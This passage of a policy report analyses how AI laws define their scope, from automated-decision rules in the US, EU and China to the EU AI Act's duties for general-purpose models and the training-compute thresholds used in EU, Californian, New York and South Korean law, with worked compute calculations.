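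California has recently taken an approach closer to New York's. The state's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and they cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decisions. According to Adams and colleagues, a decision falls outside the rules only if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. This standard requires more than signing off on the output, but the business again judges whether its own staff meet it.

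The table applies each text to one recruiter, who sees a machine-learning score, gives it the same weight as an interview and a work sample, and can overrule it.

| Text | Role the machine must play | Is the recruiter's tool covered? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decides alone, or the decision draws strongly on its output | Probably not |
| Algorithmic Accountability bill, 2022 | Its result serves as a basis for the decision | Yes, if the company is large enough |
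| EU AI Act, 2024 | Its intended purpose is to evaluate job candidates | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 (never in effect) | Its output can alter the decision | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 | Materially influences the decision | Probably |
| New York City, final rule of 2023 | Outweighs every other criterion, or overrules people | No |
| California privacy rules, 2025 | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | No, if the recruiter really reviews the score |

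All of these texts concern the same activity, and most avoid the question of what AI is. They still disagree about an ordinary case.

### China regulates the service

The rules of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, apply to services offered to the public. The regulator already supervised the content of websites and apps, so it could extend its existing powers to each new kind of software without first defining AI.

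China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They apply to online services that use algorithms to rank, select, filter or push information, or to schedule work. Users must be able to switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Services may not lead minors into addiction, and delivery platforms must protect their drivers' pay and rest when an algorithm assigns orders. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm with the regulator. Video feeds were therefore among the first things China regulated, although negotiators left them off the EU's high-risk list.

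Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023, covering software that generates or alters text, images, voices and video. They require labels on content that could mislead the public, and a person's consent before anyone edits their face or voice. The measures on generative AI, which took effect that August, apply to services offered to the public. Providers must keep unlawful content out of those services and are also responsible for the legality of the data used to train their models.

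In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, a provider would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Because the draft defines its scope by the service, it applies whether or not the program has a physical body. It therefore covers attachment to programs on a screen, which the European Parliament's robot rules had left out.

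A Chinese court also placed criminal responsibility at the level of the service when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added drew out the obscene content. That reasoning would give no grounds for blaming another company that had built a homework tutor on the same model.

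However, correcting a service can leave a fault in the model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT, partly because of how OpenAI had collected personal data to train the model behind it. OpenAI added disclosures and the service returned. Sun and colleagues point out that the personal data may have remained embedded in the model, which the remedy did not change.

China's approach has a larger, deliberate gap. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption protects research from a regulator mainly concerned with what the public reads. But the measures would also impose no duties on a laboratory that trained a very capable model and used it only for its own work. If the model helped staff find weaknesses in other companies' computers,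 the regulator would not learn of it through its rules on services. Other Chinese laws, such as those on cybersecurity, might still apply to what the staff then did.

### Models with no fixed use

Laws that regulate uses classify a tool by its purpose, but a general-purpose language model has no specific purpose. The same chatbot can suggest recipes and rank job applicants. Adams and colleagues compare the difference between single-purpose tools and these models to that between a calculator and a computer. Developers can no longer foresee most of what customers will do, and more companies share responsibility for the result. Kaminski observes that lawmakers had treated the automated decision-maker as their standard case, and that generative AI and foundation models disrupted this approach, especially in the EU.

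Defenders of use-based law reply that the harm still comes from how a model is used, not from its existence. An applicant loses a job offer when a manager asks the chatbot for a ranking and follows it. A law on hiring decisions can apply to that manager's employer without classifying the model. Kaminski similarly asks whether lawmakers should define "bad AI acts rather than bad AI actors". The AI Act partly follows this reasoning, since a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can itself acquire the duties of a provider.

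The reply is largely right about unfair decisions, though it places somewhat of a burden on the employer, which cannot inspect the training data and would have to repeat tests that the model's developer could do once for everybody. It works much less well if the user is a criminal. Someone who uses a model to write malware will not file an impact assessment, and a list of regulated uses does not require the developer to test the model for that ability before release. The EU's legislators kept their list of uses and eventually added separate duties for general-purpose models.

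## General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU imposes separate duties for general-purpose models on the view that the law should regulate a model before anyone builds it into a product. If a language model has learned to rate people lower when their names sound foreign, a recruitment program, a bank's chatbot and a school's marking tool built on it may all inherit the bias. Only the developer can retrain the model and so correct all three.

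Members of the European Parliament made much the same argument. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023) reports that they wanted to settle the position of model developers because one model can end up in a great many products. An early draft of their text, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), called for testing the general model for "unforeseen vulnerabilities", with help from competent evaluators. Developers do not design a language model's abilities one by one, so they may not know what it can do. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the Commission's original proposal was a poor fit for such models.

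The argument supports regulating models as well as products, but it does not show that regulating models is enough. Companies that build products add their own instructions, data and filters, which can create faults that the model alone does not have, as in the AlienChat case.

### The Council changes its mind

The table shows what each version of the AI Act would have required for general-purpose AI.

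| Text | Object | Who owed what |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None specific to general-purpose AI | Providers of high-risk systems had duties, whatever the system was built on |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | General-purpose systems | Original developer: nothing. Anyone who gave the system a regulated purpose: all the duties of a provider |
| French draft, May 2022 | General-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses | Original developer: most of the high-risk requirements |
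| Council position (Czech text), December 2022 | The same | Original developer: requirements that the Commission would adapt later |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Foundation models | Developer: testing, data checks and documentation before release |
| Spanish draft, November 2023 | General-purpose models | Developer: evaluation, documentation and copyright measures; more for systemic risk |
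| Final act, 2024 | General-purpose models | Developer: documentation and copyright measures; evaluation and risk reduction only for systemic risk |

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose and did not mention systems without one. Slovenia's draft added an article on such systems to limit the act's coverage. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), putting a general-purpose system on the market should not make it subject to any of the act's requirements.

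Under the Slovenian text, a software company that bought a general text generator and turned it into a program for ranking job applicants would have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to vouch for the quality of training data it had never seen, and the generator's developer would not have had to answer the company's questions.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and shifted much of this burden to the original developer. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), required developers whose systems might have high-risk uses to manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation, meet standards of accuracy and security, and help the companies that built high-risk products. The draft left out the requirements for activity logs and human oversight, which depend more on the finished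 product.

Two exemptions would have weakened the French draft considerably. A developer could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it acted in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The draft also exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether, so a laboratory with 200 employees and modest sales could have released an extremely capable model without any duties under these articles.

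The Czech text, which the Council adopted in December 2022, kept developers responsible but let the Commission adapt the requirements later. The document that contains it, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council's drafts therefore contradict *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), which attributes the act's coverage of general-purpose AI to the surprise that large language models caused in late 2022. That explanation works better for Parliament, whose members were still writing their version.

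### How many tasks make a system general?

The French and Czech texts defined a general-purpose system as one that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or pattern detection. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warned that this might cover methods as simple as linear regression. Even a program that only transcribes speech would have counted. In a survey the paper cites, 45% of EU start-ups thought the definition covered their systems, and another 13% were unsure.

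Researchers and policy analysts had proposed at least five alternative definitions. One described systems that can perform a range of distinct tasks, including some they were not intentionally trained for. Another concerned purposes the original provider had not foreseen, and a third emphasised training on especially large datasets. A fourth resembled the first but counted only valuable tasks. The most concrete would have covered any system that scored above a set percentage on an official EU test of generality, but it did not specify the percentage, and the test did not exist.

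Uuk and colleagues compared four ways to decide whether a system is general:

- *Quantity.* Officials count the distinct tasks that a system can perform. The result depends on their list. One American catalogue of occupations contains 19,500 tasks and separates "recommending" economic policies from "advising" on them, while a broader version has only about 300 activities.
- *Performance.* Officials count only the tasks that the system does well. This excludes a crude autocomplete program that could in theory write a report. But somebody has to choose the tests, and developers may understate what their systems can do to avoid scrutiny.
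- *Adaptability.* Officials check how easily the system takes on a new task, with few examples or none. The game AI Dungeon used the language model GPT-3 only for fantasy stories, yet players found prompts that gave them access to its other abilities.
- *Emergence.* Officials look for abilities that appear as a system grows and that smaller versions lack. Nobody can reliably identify these in advance, so failing to find any proves little.

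They recommended the four approaches as a starting point and did not choose among them. Adaptability seems closest to the reason for regulating these systems separately, because a developer cannot list every use of a system that customers can easily adapt to new tasks. Quantity and performance are easier to write into a statute, and the final act relies mainly on them.

### From foundation models to general-purpose models

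In June 2023 Parliament moved the object of regulation from systems to "foundation models", which it defined by their training on broad data, their design for general output and their adaptability to many tasks. This definition no longer covered a simple regression. Members had some trouble classifying these models. Their April draft called a foundation model an AI system, the committee version quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called it an AI model, and the adopted text called it an "AI system model".

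The duties Parliament proposed for foundation models applied regardless of how customers planned to use the model. They also applied whether the developer sold it separately or inside a product, according to Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. The law firm thought models such as GPT-3 would probably have had to leave the market at once if these rules had been in force. Generative models faced further duties, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that companies that only used a foundation model had no duties under this article, but might still fall under the rules for high-risk systems.

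In November 2023, after lobbying by European AI companies, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risk came from how people applied AI rather than from the models themselves. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. This would have left Parliament's main addition to the act with almost no legal force.

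Spain, which then chaired the Council, offered a compromise on 28 November. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) described its duties for models as "very limited" and let developers show compliance through codes of practice. Every developer would still have had to evaluate its model, document it, respect copyright and make generated content detectable. Developers of models that posed a systemic risk would have had extra duties. A model could qualify as a systemic risk through its abilities or its reach, and the draft presumed sufficient reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

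Another draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), would have exempted models with public parameters and an open-source licence from most of these duties. Negotiators reached a deal in early December. The final act keeps Spain's term, "general-purpose AI model", and two-tier division, but requires evaluations only for models with systemic risk. A model is now presumed to be in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The act also moves the duty to mark generated content to the providers of AI systems.

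Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition applies whether the developer offers the model as a download or through an online service, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The article does not list the tasks or specify how many make a wide range.

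### Uses that developers do not control

BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected to the Council's plans, arguing that broad rules for general-purpose systems contradicted the act's principle of regulating according to risk. A company that sells a translation model cannot know whether a customer will use it to translate restaurant menus or asylum interviews, and preparing for every possibility would be expensive.

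The objection was strong against the French draft, which required developers to read references to a system's "intended purpose" as covering its possible high-risk uses. It is much weaker against Chapter V of the final act, which sets the duties for general-purpose models. A developer has to document its model, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The company that sells a product for asylum interviews, not the model's developer, has to show that it is fit for that purpose, and it needs the developer's information to do so well.

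Developers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation if they publish the parameters and make no money from the model. They must still have a copyright policy and summarize the content used for training. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk.

The objection still partly applies to models with systemic risk, because their developers must assess and reduce dangers that depend partly on what other people do with the models. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. A developer that publishes the parameters gives up that control, but it can test the model beforehand and decide whether to publish. It is therefore reasonable to ask what the developer checked, but much less reasonable to hold it responsible for everything that other people later do.

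### A number in place of a list of tasks

Developers still had to work out whether their models were general-purpose. The European Commission concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, that it was not feasible to list precisely the tasks such a model must be able to perform. It proposed an indicative test instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language, as text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video.

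The number comes from a recital suggesting that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Training compute combines both quantities, since it is roughly proportional to their product. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and a larger model reaches it with fewer tokens.

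The draft guidelines apparently set the threshold ten times lower. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* reported that a third of the original threshold was about 3 × 10^21 operations, which implies a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its reference models were unrepresentative, because academic and other non-commercial groups had built them only for research. Even the higher threshold covers many models: the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 above it, and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

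The Commission tied the compute threshold to these outputs because it thinks language gives a model an unusually wide range of abilities, including reasoning. A chess program or weather model trained with 10^24 operations therefore does not meet the criterion. A speech transcription model trained with the same amount of compute does, because it produces text, but the Commission still would not classify it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can count as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks.

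These exceptions make the guidelines fairer but less certain. Developers can use the number to get a quick first answer, but a disputed case still depends on how many tasks count as a wide range. The list of outputs could also become outdated. A model that controlled many kinds of robots would fail the test however general it was, because its outputs would be movements, and officials would have to rely on the exception. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can revise them without amending the act. It has said that it may use benchmarks of ability in future.

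### A company modifies a bought model

Many companies buy a model and *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Under one of the act's recitals, this can produce a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the act does not settle how much modification creates a new model, or who is then responsible.

The Commission treats the buyer of a general-purpose model as a provider only if the buyer significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is further training by the buyer that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

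Take a Dutch software company that buys a model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on about 14.3 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, the original training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the limit for the buyer is 2 × 10^24. The company fine-tunes all the parameters on two billion tokens of court judgments:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) = 8.4 × 10^20 operations

The limit is about 2,400 times this amount. To reach it, the company would need to train on about 4.8 trillion tokens, a third of the amount used in the original training. Since the number of parameters stays the same, the rule in effect depends on whether the company has trained on a third as much text as the developer did.

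The Dutch company therefore does not become the model's provider. But if it sells the fine-tuned model as a tool to help judges interpret the law, it will probably be the provider of a high-risk AI system. If its fine-tuning had crossed the limit, it would also have had to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, but only for its own modification. Anyone who crosses the limit when modifying a model that poses a systemic risk also takes on the heavier duties and must notify the Commission.

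If the developer instead keeps its compute secret and the buyer cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^25 if the model poses a systemic risk). In this example the new limit is 60 times stricter, so the developer's secrecy puts the buyer at a disadvantage. The Dutch company is still well below the new limit.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet the one-third criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. A bigger weakness is that compute measures the effort behind a change better than its effect. Sun and colleagues note that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, while much heavier training may change its behaviour less. The Commission could still treat whoever removed the safeguards as a provider, because the criterion is only an indication of a significant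 change. But a company that relies only on the criterion after such light fine-tuning will conclude that it has no duties as a model provider.

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life. The developer therefore does not need new paperwork for every update but must keep its existing documentation current. It is less clear who modifies a model when a customer pays for fine-tuning through the developer's online service. The Commission would decide case by case, and who controls the parameters may be an important factor.

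### Where the model ends

Applying these rules requires distinguishing a change to a model from a change to the system around it. Hermanns and colleagues point out that the act does not define "AI model". A recital states only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The boundary matters most for general-purpose models, because the act does not directly regulate models with a single purpose.

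Sun and colleagues looked for a clearer boundary between models and systems by screening 896 academic papers, 37 of which met their criteria, and reading more than 80 official, technical and policy documents. They trace much of the confusion to the OECD, whose definition of an AI system the EU largely copied. The OECD's 2024 memorandum describes a model variously as a component of a system, a representation of something in the world and a function that turns inputs into outputs. The EU has to choose among these descriptions because it assigns duties by model and system, whereas the OECD left legal responsibility to others.

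Under the proposed line, the model includes only the trained parameters and their architecture. Some developers fine-tune a model by adding a small set of new parameters, called an adapter, and leaving the original ones unchanged. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters. If the Dutch company instead connected the unmodified model to a searchable database of judgments, it would change only the system. Its customers might get very similar answers from either product.

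Safety filters are harder to classify as part of the model or part of the system. A filter can be a list of forbidden words or a small trained model. The review's tables indicate that a trained filter might be part of the model, but its discussion of EU law treats output filters as part of the system. The difference could matter because, under the EU's code of practice, developers can use filters to reduce a model's systemic risk. A customer who runs the same parameters without the filter has altered the model if the filter is part of it, and otherwise has only built a less protected system.

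Companies' own labels do not help much in distinguishing a model from a system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues support a proposal that each developer should state in its documentation what it counts as the model. Inspectors could check such a statement, although a developer would have an incentive to define the model in the way that gives it the fewest obligations. The review partly guards against this by stating that a company that sells a model together with other components remains a model provider.

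A dispute over the American company Clearview AI shows that treating the parts of an AI system separately can affect which of them are restricted. Clearview collected photographs of faces from public websites and converted them into numerical codes, which its software compares with a picture that a customer uploads. By 2024 its database held more than 50 billion images. The company argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database. A US settlement in 2022 restricted access to the database but not the algorithm, which Clearview could still sell on its own. European regulators objected to the whole process, from collecting the photographs to encoding the faces.

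Differences in privacy law explain most of this contrast, and a definition of "model" would not have removed those differences. Under the proposed distinction, the algorithm is the model and the database is part of the system. But Sun and colleagues also treat questions about training data as questions about the model, because the data shape its parameters. Clearview had trained its system on scraped photographs, so a regulator that objected to the scraping would have reason to examine the algorithm as well as the database.

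## Training compute as the legal line

Under the EU's definition, a developer has to judge whether its model can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A compute threshold gives the developer a number to check instead. Duties, or a presumption of risk, apply once training uses more than a set number of operations. Since 2023 the US government, the EU, South Korea and several American states have adopted such thresholds, nearly always at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at either number, but the case for a threshold does not depend on such evidence.

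### The case for a threshold

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, wanted to regulate models that might seriously endanger the public, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. But no one could reliably tell before training which models would have such abilities. The 24 contributors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, therefore considered several other ways to define which models to cover. The simplest was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a certain number of operations.

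*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the argument more fully, and much of it concerns timing. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so the developer has to budget for the operations before the run starts. A law can therefore require the developer to protect the model against theft during training. A duty that depended on test results could not apply that early, because there would be no finished model to test.

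Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test result. A company can design a model to do badly on an official test and still sell its abilities, but if it cuts the number of training operations and keeps the same methods, it gets a weaker model. Outsiders can also check how much compute was used, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or code.

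Finally, training runs that use more operations cost more, so a threshold exempts most small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and of 10^25 at about $7 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and counting only the final training run. Anderljung and colleagues put 10^26 at close to $100 million or more, and the European Commission puts 10^25 at tens of millions of euros. By any of these estimates, a threshold of 10^26 exempts nearly every university and start-up. This protection weakens as chips improve, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

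Training compute is only a rough measure of danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and want regulators to use it only as a first filter. Officials would look more closely at the few models above the threshold, then use test results to decide which safeguards the developer needs. American environmental officials similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

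The filter argument implies that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. Compute alone can reasonably trigger duties to notify a regulator and test a model. It should not trigger expensive safeguards unless the developer can drop them after showing that the model is safe. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should ignore compute altogether. A biased hiring program, for example, harms applicants regardless of how much compute was used to train its model.

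Anderljung and colleagues already saw that a fixed threshold could fail as training methods improve. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so dangerous models become more likely below the threshold. They suggested lowering the threshold by formula, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. They also worried that one developer might publish a model just below the threshold and another might train it further, so they proposed a few light duties on publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

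### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This is the rule of thumb behind the EU's 10^23 criterion. The formula multiplies by 6 because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

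A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, needs:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

These are roughly the figures for two models that Meta released in 2024, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The 70B model is below both common thresholds. The 405B model is at nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25, but it would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26. It is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law, while California's law on frontier models does not apply to it.

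A developer can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, it would take 5,300 A100s ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations. In practice it would take longer, because chips never run at full speed throughout.

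PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces Commission examples of both methods. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula. Another model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's later H100s and comes to 6.5 × 10^23, which implies that the chips averaged about half their top speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission that Heim co-authored, recommends that developers report both figures. Officials would have reason to ask questions if the two figures were far apart or if a model performed unusually well for its declared compute.

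Regulators mostly cannot yet check the compute figures that companies give them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all the jurisdictions it examines rely on self-reported figures. Cloud companies could help verify a customer's figure, but Erben and colleagues found that the EU's legal authority to demand data from them was unclear. If a developer uses its own data centre, there is no cloud company that could verify its figure.

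Developers need to know which operations count toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler would include only *pre-training*, the long initial run on a large body of text, because later fine-tuning usually used about 1% of the total compute and many developers fine-tune the same model. The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's SB 53 likewise includes a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

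The wider count looks better now than it did in early 2024. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. If an American developer spent the same share on post-training and used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, its total would be about 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 would cover that model, but a law with the same threshold that counted only pre-training would not.

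### Why 10^26 and 10^25

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, uses 10^26 operations of training compute only as an example of a threshold. Anderljung and colleagues introduced the figure with "for example" in one place and "say" in another, and stated that they had no definite recommendation. Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at the same number. The order contains no explanation of the figure and no reference to the paper, so the match suggests, but does not prove, that the paper influenced the order.

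The threshold's effect is clearer than its origin. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported above 10^26. The order had therefore set its threshold just above the most capable models of the day, so that the government would hear about the next generation early. Companies had to tell the government about such models while still planning them, describe how they protected the parameters from theft, and share the results of safety tests. These duties suited a first filter because they mostly involved providing information.

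The order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had very fast internal networks. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the order proved compute reporting was workable. That conclusion seems too strong, because the order lasted only 15 months and nobody tested whether dishonest companies could evade it.

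The order's lower threshold for biology, 10^23 operations, has weaker support. Heim and Koessler doubted that it made sense for specialised tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, because their abilities depend more on data quality than on compute. These tools also need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to include them could cover a great many laboratories.

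The EU set a lower threshold, within the range of compute used to train existing models. In December 2023 the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the Commission, the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission, say only that this was "likely" the reason, so the negotiators apparently did not publish a fuller explanation.

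Some critics thought the 10^25 threshold was too high, and others thought it was too low. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) thought it too high because GPT-4 was the only model he was sure exceeded it, though Google's Gemini and one or two others might. France thought it too low, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024). A higher threshold would have given Mistral, a French model developer, more room to grow. France withdrew its objection before the member states approved the text in February 2024.

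Hacker and France may have been considering different years. The compute behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, a rate that takes it from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. A threshold that covered one or two models in 2023 was therefore bound to cover many more before long. In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would include older models that probably posed no systemic risk and officials could examine only a limited number. They thought a threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that dozens of models would soon exceed 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

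The act allows two corrections when the compute threshold misclassifies a model. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, taking into account its training data, its abilities and how many people use it. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 can therefore still face the heavier duties, but it doesn't have to disprove anything until the Commission acts.

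The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers can realistically know in advance because they plan training carefully and allocate the compute at the outset, according to a recital cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run begins. A notice at that stage alerts officials to a coming model but can include little information about what it will be able to do.

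Heim and Koessler judged the AI Act mostly consistent with using training compute as a first filter, but had reservations because it also requires developers to reduce systemic risks, which goes beyond reporting and testing. They thought the code of practice could solve this by matching safeguards to each model's evaluation results.

### California tries a cost test

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

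An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well on common tests as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second clause accounted for improvements in training methods, since a developer that later got the same performance from 10^25 operations would still have been covered. But it would also have applied to cheaper and cheaper models over time, and a small company could not have relied on a count of operations to know that it was exempt.

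Legislators removed the clause and added a cost test. The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model came under the bill only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million.

With the cost test, progress would narrow the bill's scope rather than widen it. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million already bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024, so the bill would not have covered a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cost $84 million. If a dollar buys twice as many operations two years later, a model can use twice as many before it reaches the cost threshold, and better methods also get more capability from each operation. Small developers gained certainty, but the bill would have missed increasingly capable models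 unless officials lowered the operations threshold and legislators lowered the cost threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

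The first objection does not apply to a threshold used only as a filter, because such a threshold does not certify the models below it as safe. The objection is stronger against SB 1047, which attached demanding duties directly to size and cost. But the rules Newsom preferred, based on the setting where a model is used, would not have fixed the problem he described. They deal with a hospital that relies on a faulty program, but do little about a criminal who uses a general model to design a weapon. Covering small models would also have put more companies under the bill, though he was worried about its effect on innovation.

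An expert group that Newsom convened afterwards reported in June 2025 that compute was the most attractive measure based on a model's cost, but that it generally worked best in combination with others. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, kept the 10^26 threshold, dropped the cost test and reserved its strictest duties for developers with revenue of more than $500 million. It also requires a yearly review of its definitions. Developers' main duties are to publish safety information and report incidents, so the threshold that Newsom had criticised now triggered much lighter obligations. By Heim and Koessler's rule, the threshold suited these obligations better, although the law offers less protection than the vetoed bill would have.

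### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a cost test like SB 1047's. The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs, if the larger model was a frontier model and the smaller one's own compute cost more than $5 million. This addressed a weakness in counting operations, because a distilled model can acquire much of the larger model's ability at a small fraction of the cost.

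Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought its main definitions close to California's. The strictest duties now depend on revenue of more than $500 million instead of on spending. For example, a young company that has used 2 × 10^26 operations and has revenue of $50 million a year would have spent about $140 million on training at Heim and Koessler's prices. The June 2025 version would have treated it as a large developer, but the amended act does not. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315.

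South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree also uses 10^26 operations to identify the models that trigger extra safety duties. Unlike the American states, Korea combines this threshold with other conditions.

| Text | Compute threshold | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Nothing for models; a separate threshold for computing clusters |
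| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Developer may rebut the presumption; Commission may designate models below it |
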